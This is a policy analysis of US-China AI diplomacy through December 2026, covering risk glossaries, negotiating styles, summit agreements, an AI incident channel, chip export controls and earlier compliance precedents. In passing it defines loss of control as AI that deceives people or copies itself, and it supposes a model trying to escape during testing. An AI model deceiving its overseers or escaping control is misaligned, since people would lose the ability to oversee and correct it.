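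The teams later proposed 20 terms related to AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, and each team defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), defines controllability as the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions and output. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive people, improve itself or copy itself.

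Even English speakers may not agree with these definitions. The American glossary defines an existential risk as something that could permanently harm a fifth of the world's population or make half of the world's infrastructure unusable. Many AI researchers use the term only for human extinction or something similarly permanent. American negotiators could therefore disagree among themselves about what a treaty against "existential risk" covers.

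Governments can also choose a definition because it suits them. In the American glossary, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, China counted a weapon as a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but under its own definition the ban would have covered very few weapons that an army would want. Governments can use a glossary to find a disagreement like this one, but they still have to settle it.

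### Negotiating styles

Much of what Americans believe about Chinese negotiators comes from Cold War research. In a study for the RAND Corporation, Richard Solomon, who worked on China policy in the White House in the 1970s, examined the record of official talks held between 1967 and 1984. He found that Chinese officials cultivated particular Americans as "old friends" and then appealed to the friendship when they wanted something. They also pressed for early agreement on general principles, which they could later accuse the Americans of violating. The political scientist Lucian Pye interviewed businesspeople for *Chinese Commercial Negotiating Style* (1982) and also found that Chinese negotiators wanted to settle principles before details.

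This research is useful for preparing a delegation but is weak evidence that culture prevents agreements. It relies heavily on one side's experience, and China has changed enormously since then. It also doesn't show that these tactics are specifically Chinese, since negotiators from many countries flatter their counterparts and try to get commitments early. And the two countries established diplomatic relations during the period Solomon studied, despite everything he described.

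There is better evidence for a difference in how people build trust. In a 2009 study of managers' professional networks, Roy Chua, Michael Morris and Paul Ingram found that personal affection and confidence in someone's competence were more closely linked for Chinese managers than for American ones. If the same is true of officials, sending the same people to every meeting would help. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met 12 times by February 2025, so some experts have had time to get to know each other. But officials have to follow instructions, unlike managers who choose whom they work with, and a friendship between two negotiators won't persuade either government to give up an advantage.

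### Misunderstanding or real disagreement?

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) make the best-known case for optimism in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, rather than fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between cultures. They draw on a 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions.

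China's social credit system was a collection of separate systems, and financial institutions issued most of the scores, but Western accounts often describe a single score that the government gives every citizen. Westerners also tend to assume that China doesn't care about data privacy, though in 2019 its police ministry investigated 683 apps and banned 100 for violating privacy standards. Chinese scholars make mistakes too, such as treating American privacy rules as typical of the whole West. Mistakes can also feed fears of an AI race. For example, widely quoted American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

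ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also think people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls, who called it an "overlapping consensus". Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, can both support human rights even though they disagree about the individual's place in the universe. Similarly, an American might want people to be able to shut down any AI because she values individual freedom, and a Chinese official might want the same because he doesn't want a machine to threaten the party's authority.

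Critics worry that such rules will be too vague to mean anything, or will collapse because they lack a shared foundation. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule is more stable if several traditions support it for their own reasons. That seems right as long as those reasons last. If the official in the example came to believe that an AI without an off switch would strengthen the party, he would lose his reason to support the rule.

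More recent research suggests that shared principles can hide disagreement. Many participants in *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of AI ethics in different cultures, said that widely used frameworks fail outside the places where they were developed because they rely on a particular understanding of harm or fairness. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that countries may interpret the same principle differently. For example, the 2019 Beijing AI Principles call for respect for privacy, freedom and autonomy, but a foreign government can learn little from them about what Chinese companies must do.

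Understanding a rival does not always make it easier to trust. In 2026, Tsinghua CISS observed that both governments increasingly treated AI safety as a strategic issue, yet their mistrust was growing. When China launched an international AI organization in Shanghai, some people in Washington saw it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain. China objects to export controls on chips because it understands that they are meant to keep its AI companies behind.

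ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues don't measure how much of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, so their examples show that it contributes but not that it is the main cause. They make a stronger case that talking about cultural differences can do harm. In 2019, a senior State Department official described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization". Some workshop participants knew of meetings about the consequences of Chinese AI progress that had excluded Chinese people. If Americans assume that the two cultures are incompatible, they have little reason to find out what Chinese officials would accept.

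Misunderstanding could be most dangerous in a crisis. Xiao warns that governments may find it hard to tell whether an AI has malfunctioned or someone has used it to attack them. They could confuse the two even if they understood each other's values perfectly.

### Where official documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues provide more systematic evidence about official concerns by comparing 44 American and Chinese documents. They adapted their categories from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and looked at proposed remedies as well as risks. Because they read the documents in the original languages, they were less likely to mistake a translator's choice of words for agreement.

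Both countries' documents called for reliable systems and for algorithms that people can understand, and both said governments should consult many different groups about AI. Testing specialists could compare methods in these areas without first settling a dispute about values.

Privacy was the main exception, but that doesn't prove that Chinese people care less about it. China passed a comprehensive law on personal data in 2021, and Congress had not passed an equivalent by April 2024, when Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents. The difference may reflect the two countries' laws more than their people's values.

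This kind of comparison can miss disagreements about what a shared word requires. A call for transparency, for example, might mean telling the public how an algorithm works or only telling a regulator. Chinese rules require companies to register certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, which makes those algorithms more transparent to the state than to users. Negotiators can therefore take a good list of subjects from the documents, but they would still have to agree on exactly what companies must do.

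### Gene-edited babies and caution without a treaty

Grace thinks countries with "fairly disparate cultures" have often become cautious about the same technologies without an explicit agreement. Her examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which hardly anyone pursues even though they could make a country more competitive. If she is right, the United States and China might also each restrict dangerous AI for their own reasons.

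The Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui tested that caution in November 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make the girls resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists quickly condemned the experiment, as did many scientists abroad. Chinese health regulations had forbidden this use of embryos since 2003, but breaking them was not in itself a crime.

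In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then tightened its laws. A new article of the civil code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to follow the law and ethical standards. Since March 2021, implanting an edited or cloned human embryo has been a crime in serious cases, with a maximum sentence of seven years. National ethics guidelines issued in 2024 again ruled out using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

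The United States reached a similar position by different means, and no treaty required either country to do so. Since 2015, Congress has used its annual budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would create babies from edited embryos.

The case is good evidence that neither China's culture nor its government makes it indifferent to the ethics of technology. But it is a poor guide to whether Beijing would restrict frontier AI. He was one scientist with no powerful industry behind him, and punishing him helped repair the reputation of Chinese science. His technique was risky and had no proven benefit, so China gave up little by banning it. The authorities also acted only after the babies were born, which would be too late for an AI that nobody could switch off.

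Grace's list of slowed technologies also includes several that some countries restricted while others expanded their use. Germany closed its last nuclear power plants in 2023 while China was building many new ones. France banned fracking in 2011, but in the United States it became a huge industry. Countries seem more likely to be similarly cautious when a technology is widely stigmatized and its benefits are uncertain. Advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, so governments have more reason to pursue it than gene-edited babies.

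### Comparing China with Japan and South Korea

Culture does not seem to determine AI policy. Japan and South Korea share a Confucian heritage with China, but they have often sided with the United States. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, endorsed a blueprint for the responsible military use of AI, but China did not. Japan and South Korea also joined the US-led Pax Silica.

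Japan and South Korea also have different AI policies at home. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on voluntary cooperation and has no fines. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also caution against treating "Eastern" thought as a single tradition, since philosophy differs considerably among China, Japan and Korea.

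Japan and South Korea are both democracies that depend on the United States for their defense, so the comparison can't show whether political system or national interest matters more, but it suggests that together they explain more than culture does. Changes within the United States support the same conclusion. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, without any comparable change in American culture.

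China's decisions can also change faster than its culture. Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

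## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their leaders have also said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, according to the American side, that humans should be involved in major military operations. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has accepted a limit on how powerful its companies' models may become.

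### From Bletchley to Lima

In November 2023, both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, along with 26 other countries and the EU. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They promised to identify shared risks, study them and develop policies to deal with them. But each country could choose its own policies, so a government could keep its promise without restricting any company.

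Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of AI. Officials held the first such talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", but the two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project or rule.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes that the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

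The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese delegation, and it seemed to treat AI as one way to steady relations with Washington. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency and the internet regulator also took part. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated AI as a security problem. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls.

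Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these discussions modest. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

The two countries did reach one agreement in the meantime, when Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, so both clearly accepted it. According to Geopolitechs, it was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

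Biden and Xi did not define human control, so a military could comply while using AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or recommend a launch. They created no way to check compliance, and a later leader could abandon the policy without breaking a treaty.

It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the nuclear agreement. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the talks with producing it. But the United States had already adopted the policy for its own forces in 2022, so the talks may only have made a joint announcement easier.

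Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's CISS, wants to extend the nuclear statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. The second proposal is more demanding because it would require the armed forces to discuss how they use AI.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, the two governments mostly argued about chips and compute. They gained another subject when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that AI could be used for large-scale attacks on American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon.

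This gave Washington a reason to talk that did not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence. Criminals could use a Chinese model to attack an American bank or an American model to attack a Chinese one. That May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, also cited Mythos when it described AI risk as a global problem.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. Bessent told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting powerful models. This was a convenient place to start because neither government would have to give up anything it wanted to do itself. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, seemed to want a broader discussion. He said the two countries should compete to be safest and "check brakes before setting off".

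Trump was less committed than Bessent. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to put in place "when we are competing with each other".

On May 19, before the White House had made any formal announcement, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the government website gov.cn. He gave no agenda, date or list of participants. Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after four months.

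### What the two sides wanted in September

By early September, American and Chinese officials were preparing for a mid-September dialogue on AI safety. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters report based on people briefed on the plans, the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. It also wanted to complain about distillation and was worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos.

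Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result that the leaders' next summit should deliver. But Asia Times reported that Chinese commentators claimed at home that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Each country could say the other had sought the talks, which may have helped both leaders justify the meeting.

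Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial, or Track II, dialogue on AI, also played a part by sounding out Chinese counterparts about the American proposals. This is clearer evidence that Track II can help governments than the resemblance between experts' recommendations and later agreements, because Mundie was passing on proposals that officials were considering.

The first exchange took place during the eighth round of trade talks, the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a short statement in which China's commerce ministry confirmed the dialogue but did not describe what anyone said. The ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The earlier Geneva talks were a separate diplomatic process.

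Putting AI into the trade talks has advantages, because the trade teams meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But after the May summit, researchers at Fudan University predicted that this would pull the dialogue toward trade, including export controls. The arrangement also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the officials responsible for continuing the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

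### The September agreement

The White House published the agreement late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its version the next day. The table compares the wording of the two versions, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

| | American text | Chinese text |
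|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Other commitment | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text doesn't use it, and neither does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference probably won't matter while officials on each side know what the other means, but it could cause trouble if someone later argued that an accident with an ordinary model was not an "SI incident".

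The lack of a definition of "incident" is a bigger problem. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. If a Chinese model tried and failed to escape during a test, Beijing could reasonably treat this as a routine laboratory result, while Washington might consider it the kind of event the channel is for.

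Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Much of the American agenda is missing from the published texts. They contain no promise that laboratories will share information about cyberattacks, and they do not mention distillation or keeping powerful models away from criminals. Officials may have discussed all of this privately, but neither government publicly committed to any of it.

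One reason was lack of time, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will the November US-China AI Dialogue Discuss?*, an article by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television. People close to the Chinese negotiators told it that both sides had left the specifics for November. The article describes three possible subjects:

- Grading risks, so that both sides agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
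- Reporting incidents, including which events a government must report, how quickly, and with what information.
- Connecting the AI talks to wider exchanges, with China taking a full part and more countries being heard.

Yuyuan Tantian also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. If Beijing officially proposed this, it would be offering a commitment that either side could be seen to break, unlike a promise to exchange views. But Chinese officials sometimes use such accounts to try out ideas without committing to them, so the article suggests that Beijing might discuss the idea but doesn't show that it would sign an agreement.

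At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI-controlled drone malfunctioned near a warship, officers might need these military communications more than the AI channel, which the Treasury negotiated.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was also quick to set limits, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He supported talking to China but rejected any international body with power over American AI companies. That position allows a channel for warnings but would probably rule out an enforced ceiling on training.

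### Shenzhen and the use of AI in war

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

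Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again. The new restrictions covered overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, which lets them use advanced chips without importing them. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, on November 19, but the chip dispute continued.

The most substantial result reported from Shenzhen is about the use of AI in war, but the evidence for it comes only from the American side. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved.

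The first of these commitments would require a person to take part in every military decision involving AI, including whether a drone fires at a truck. The other two would allow a commander to approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets. In AsiaOne's report of the interview, Bessent did not explain what makes an operation "major".

The Chinese account does not settle what the two countries have agreed. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarizes a Chinese Foreign Ministry statement that says Xi called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the ministry's account, and its article does not mention a military agreement.

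Xi's call for human control is consistent with what Bessent described, and Beijing may have accepted a military principle without announcing it. But his call was general and doesn't commit the Chinese armed forces to any limit on how they fight. In 2024, both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. Until Beijing publishes a matching commitment for the Shenzhen understanding, the nuclear statement is the stronger precedent, even though it covers far fewer weapons.

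Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could cover AI. The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, was also in Shenzhen, and he, Trump and Xi promised a dialogue on nuclear risk. That dialogue would be a natural place to discuss Sun's idea of bringing Russia into the agreement on human control.

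### The November round and Miami

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue due in November took place as a separate meeting. On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri's *What Should the US-China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (Caixin, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. Washington could perhaps count the conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the two sides exchanged views but gave no public sign that they had agreed on what counts as an incident or how to report one.

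Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Most of the announced business concerns trade. The two sides still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens to the truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks the two governments may prefer easier subjects such as farm products, which could also build trust. The governments could still announce rules for the incident channel in Miami, but they have not publicly promised to.

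### Chips for safety

In Geneva, China asked for relief from export controls, and Chinese officials still bring them up in most discussions of AI. Some people have therefore suggested that the United States sell China better chips in return for China accepting stronger safety measures.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider offering China access to chips in exchange for AI safety measures, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Chips are probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer. If Chinese leaders expect little benefit from safety measures, they may need some other reason to accept them.

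Singer thinks the United States should reject any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also thinks a grand bargain to end the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He would limit the talks to extreme risks, where he believes both countries already have reasons to cooperate.

A serious practical weakness of trading chips for safety measures is that Beijing could end the measures abruptly and China would still have working chips. The United States could reduce this risk by selling the chips gradually or requiring companies to keep them in monitored data centers, but both sides would need an inspection system before the trade could begin. Offering chips in exchange for safety measures could also encourage Beijing to withhold measures it would otherwise have adopted for its own reasons.

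Chinese demand also complicates the bargain. In November, Bessent said that China had placed few orders for the H200 chips it was already allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, permission to buy more H200s would not persuade Beijing to do much. Washington would have to offer something better, such as the B30A, a more advanced chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration has not allowed sales of the B30A, which would further reduce the United States' lead.

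Responding to an Anthropic memo that called for both tighter controls and deeper safety talks, industry analyst Paul Triolo said he thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". The tighter controls in November did not stop Xi from calling for cooperation on AI safety, but Beijing might be less patient if the United States asked it to open data centers to inspectors or keep a model off the market.

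The dispute continued after the summit. On November 24, Caixin reported that the United States had added several Southeast Asian companies to its export blacklist, including the data center operator Megaspeed.

### Declarations and the United Nations

The two countries have also signed, or refused to sign, many of the same international texts on AI. None of the texts in the table is binding on either country.

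| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Proposed | Supported |
| UN resolution on helping poorer countries use AI, July 2024 | Supported | Proposed |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Declined | Endorsed |
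| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi declaration on AI, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Carolina Principles of the G20, September 2026 | Proposed | Endorsed |

The military texts are the most relevant to Bessent's claim about Shenzhen. Earlier in 2026, both countries declined to endorse the declaration at A Coruña in Spain, a voluntary text on the responsible military use of AI. They might object less to a private understanding between two leaders than to a text that dozens of other governments helped write. Or the Shenzhen understanding may have been easier to accept because nobody had written it down in detail.

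At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the United States urged members not to create special rules for AI, and China signed the resulting text, the Carolina Principles. Chen calls this a rare case of alignment between the two countries on technology. Yet in November, Beijing promised faster AI legislation, so its signature evidently did not stop it from regulating. China's endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration does not prove that it would accept limits on AI, since it also endorsed the Carolina Principles, which discourage regulation.

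The two governments disagree more consistently about who should govern AI. China wants the UN to have the central role. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. China backed the panel, but the United States voted against appointing its 40 members in February 2026. The panel assesses evidence and has no power over companies, so the United States was opposing even a fairly weak form of international oversight.

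China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and has since launched it in Shanghai. At the July 2026 World AI Conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards at the conference. Beijing can use the organization to develop them without American approval, but standards for frontier models would do little to coordinate the two leading countries if one stayed out.

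In Shenzhen, Trump objected specifically to global rules, and he has agreed to more with Xi than his administration has accepted at the UN. For now, the two countries are therefore more likely to make progress in bilateral talks than at the UN, although Chinese experts such as Cai Cuihong do not want AI governance to become a closed club of a few powers.

### How far the agreements go

The table compares the official record with the seven forms of coordination.

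| Form | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Similar domestic rules | Some overlap, but neither government has promised the other to keep its rules |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expects one |
| Incident channel | Both governments have agreed to create one, without publishing rules for its use |
| Ban on a particular use | A joint statement on nuclear weapons, and a broader military understanding that Bessent has described |
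| Limits on training, a mutual halt, or a joint laboratory | No agreement |

A skeptic can point out that the meetings have often produced mainly a promise to meet again. The San Francisco summit led to talks in Geneva, which produced no joint result. The two countries agreed to talk at the Beijing summit in May, then left the details for November at the September summit. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up, support from the two leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". Trump and Xi could continue like this for years while companies in both countries build far more powerful AI.

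A more hopeful observer would point to progress between 2024 and 2026. The leaders met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In May they agreed to talk about it, and in September they named a specific channel. The risks they discussed had also become more concrete. Singer also sees a change in Chinese expertise. Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. If scientists on both sides measure the same dangers, a future meeting need not repeat the mismatch in Geneva.

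Talks can be useful even without a deal. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's progress, risks and weaknesses. China could learn similar things about the United States, so some American officials may prefer to say little. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

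The skeptics are right that the agreements have not required either government to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and nothing in the September texts lets either demand that the other do so. But this does not show that either would refuse a stricter agreement, because neither has publicly proposed one to the other. The most detailed known American proposal asked companies to police themselves, and the slowdown plan that Beijing rejected came from Amodei, not the US government.

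As a more telling next step, Abiri wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the obstacle is an idea that has become official American policy. Even a short list of tests that both governments required would apply to companies, unlike anything the two countries have agreed so far.

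The incident channel could also become more meaningful through use. If one government reported a dangerous failure that the other had not yet discovered, it would accept embarrassment and perhaps reveal a weakness. The report would therefore be better evidence of a willingness to cooperate than another summit statement.

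## Have China and the United States kept comparable agreements?

Both countries have kept some agreements and broken or abandoned others. After China agreed to control fentanyl, direct shipments of the drug to the United States almost stopped. But China has repeatedly refused to answer military hotlines during crises. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied with it.

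No earlier agreement between the two countries limited a technology that both considered as valuable as AI. But five cases resemble parts of a possible AI agreement: a ban on secret hacking, a limit that private factories had to obey, controls on a drug, emergency telephone lines, and cooperation between scientists who had secrets to protect.

### Commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for its own companies. The promise didn't cover spying on foreign governments and armed forces. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), senior officials would meet twice a year, and a hotline would deal with disputes over requests for help with cybercrime. Neither side gained a right to inspect anything, a gap that Mussington (2015) pointed out in *The Missing Compliance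 Framework in the 2015 U.S.–China Cybersecurity Agreement*.

Private security companies did most of the public monitoring. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American company FireEye, counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them on US networks. FireEye attributed them to 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, using clues such as their tools, working hours and language settings.

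| Month | Active intrusions by suspected Chinese groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

The 2013 figure comes from a Washington Post article quoted by China Digital Times (2016), and the other two come from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). A long break-in can count toward several months' figures, so the monthly figures add up to more than 262.

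The fall in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thinks several things contributed. Xi was bringing the armed forces' hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign made it riskier for officers to use those hackers for private gain. Security companies had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units. The United States indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. According to Lawfare, the evidence suggests that Xi's reforms were the main cause and that American pressure played a smaller part.

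Chinese economic cyber-espionage against the United States fell most steeply in the summer before the agreement, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye suggests that Beijing may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit to Washington. The agreement therefore can't have caused most of the decline, but the pressure that led to it probably contributed. It also helped that Xi was promising something he partly wanted anyway.

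By 2018, experts disagreed about whether China was keeping the agreement. The US government's National Counterintelligence and Security Center reported in *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) that Chinese hacking continued, though at lower volumes than before the agreement. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But the cybersecurity expert James Lewis told Inside Cybersecurity that most people thought the agreement was holding.

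One reason for the disagreement is that a drop in detected attacks may mean that attacks are better hidden. Segal (2018), in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, says that much of the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more selective and more skilled. He thinks the right measure is the damage to the American economy, not the number of attacks. He also cites an Australian study that concluded China was clearly or probably breaking its agreements with the United States, Australia and Germany.

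The wording also made violations easier to deny. A government can say that it didn't "knowingly" support a contractor, or that it stole a satellite design for its army rather than for a company. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found few known attacks since 2015 that blatantly broke the agreement. The clearest was by Boyusec, a nominally private Chinese company that seems to have worked for the Ministry of State Security. US prosecutors charged people connected to it with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, whose stolen technology had no military use. Beijing can answer that the United States has also hacked foreign companies, including Huawei and Brazil's Petrobras.

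An agreement that depends on motives is hard to enforce because investigators can often tell what a hacker took but not why. A ban on training AI "for offensive purposes" would have the same weakness. Limiting the size of training runs would avoid this problem because the limit would apply whatever the developer intended.

### Ozone and the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991 and had to stop producing one group of these chemicals, CFCs, by 2010. Richer countries helped pay for the phase-out through the Multilateral Fund, and China has received more from it than any other country.

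In 2018, scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, one of these gases, had been rising since 2013, even though governments reported almost no production. Researchers then traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air samples from stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan.

| Period | Estimated CFC-11 emissions from eastern China, tonnes a year |
|---|---|
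| 2008–2012 | 7,200 |
| 2014–2017 | About 15,000 |
| 2019 | 5,000 |

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, bought and tested chemicals in China and found manufacturers using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. According to Cooling Post, they used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) gives the agency's explanation that new fire and energy standards for buildings, combined with China's phase-out of a replacement chemical, had raised the price of legal ingredients. These new rules therefore helped undermine the existing ban on CFC-11.

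At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation condemned the agency's "baseless accusations" and said that nine of the 19 companies named had shown no sign of CFC-11. But at the next meeting, in November, China called its own monitoring "extremely weak" and described a national crackdown. By then inspectors had visited 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in the products of ten, and discovered two illegal production sites with 29.9 tonnes between them. Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* notes that the parties had also brought the Multilateral Fund into their review, which made financial penalties possible.

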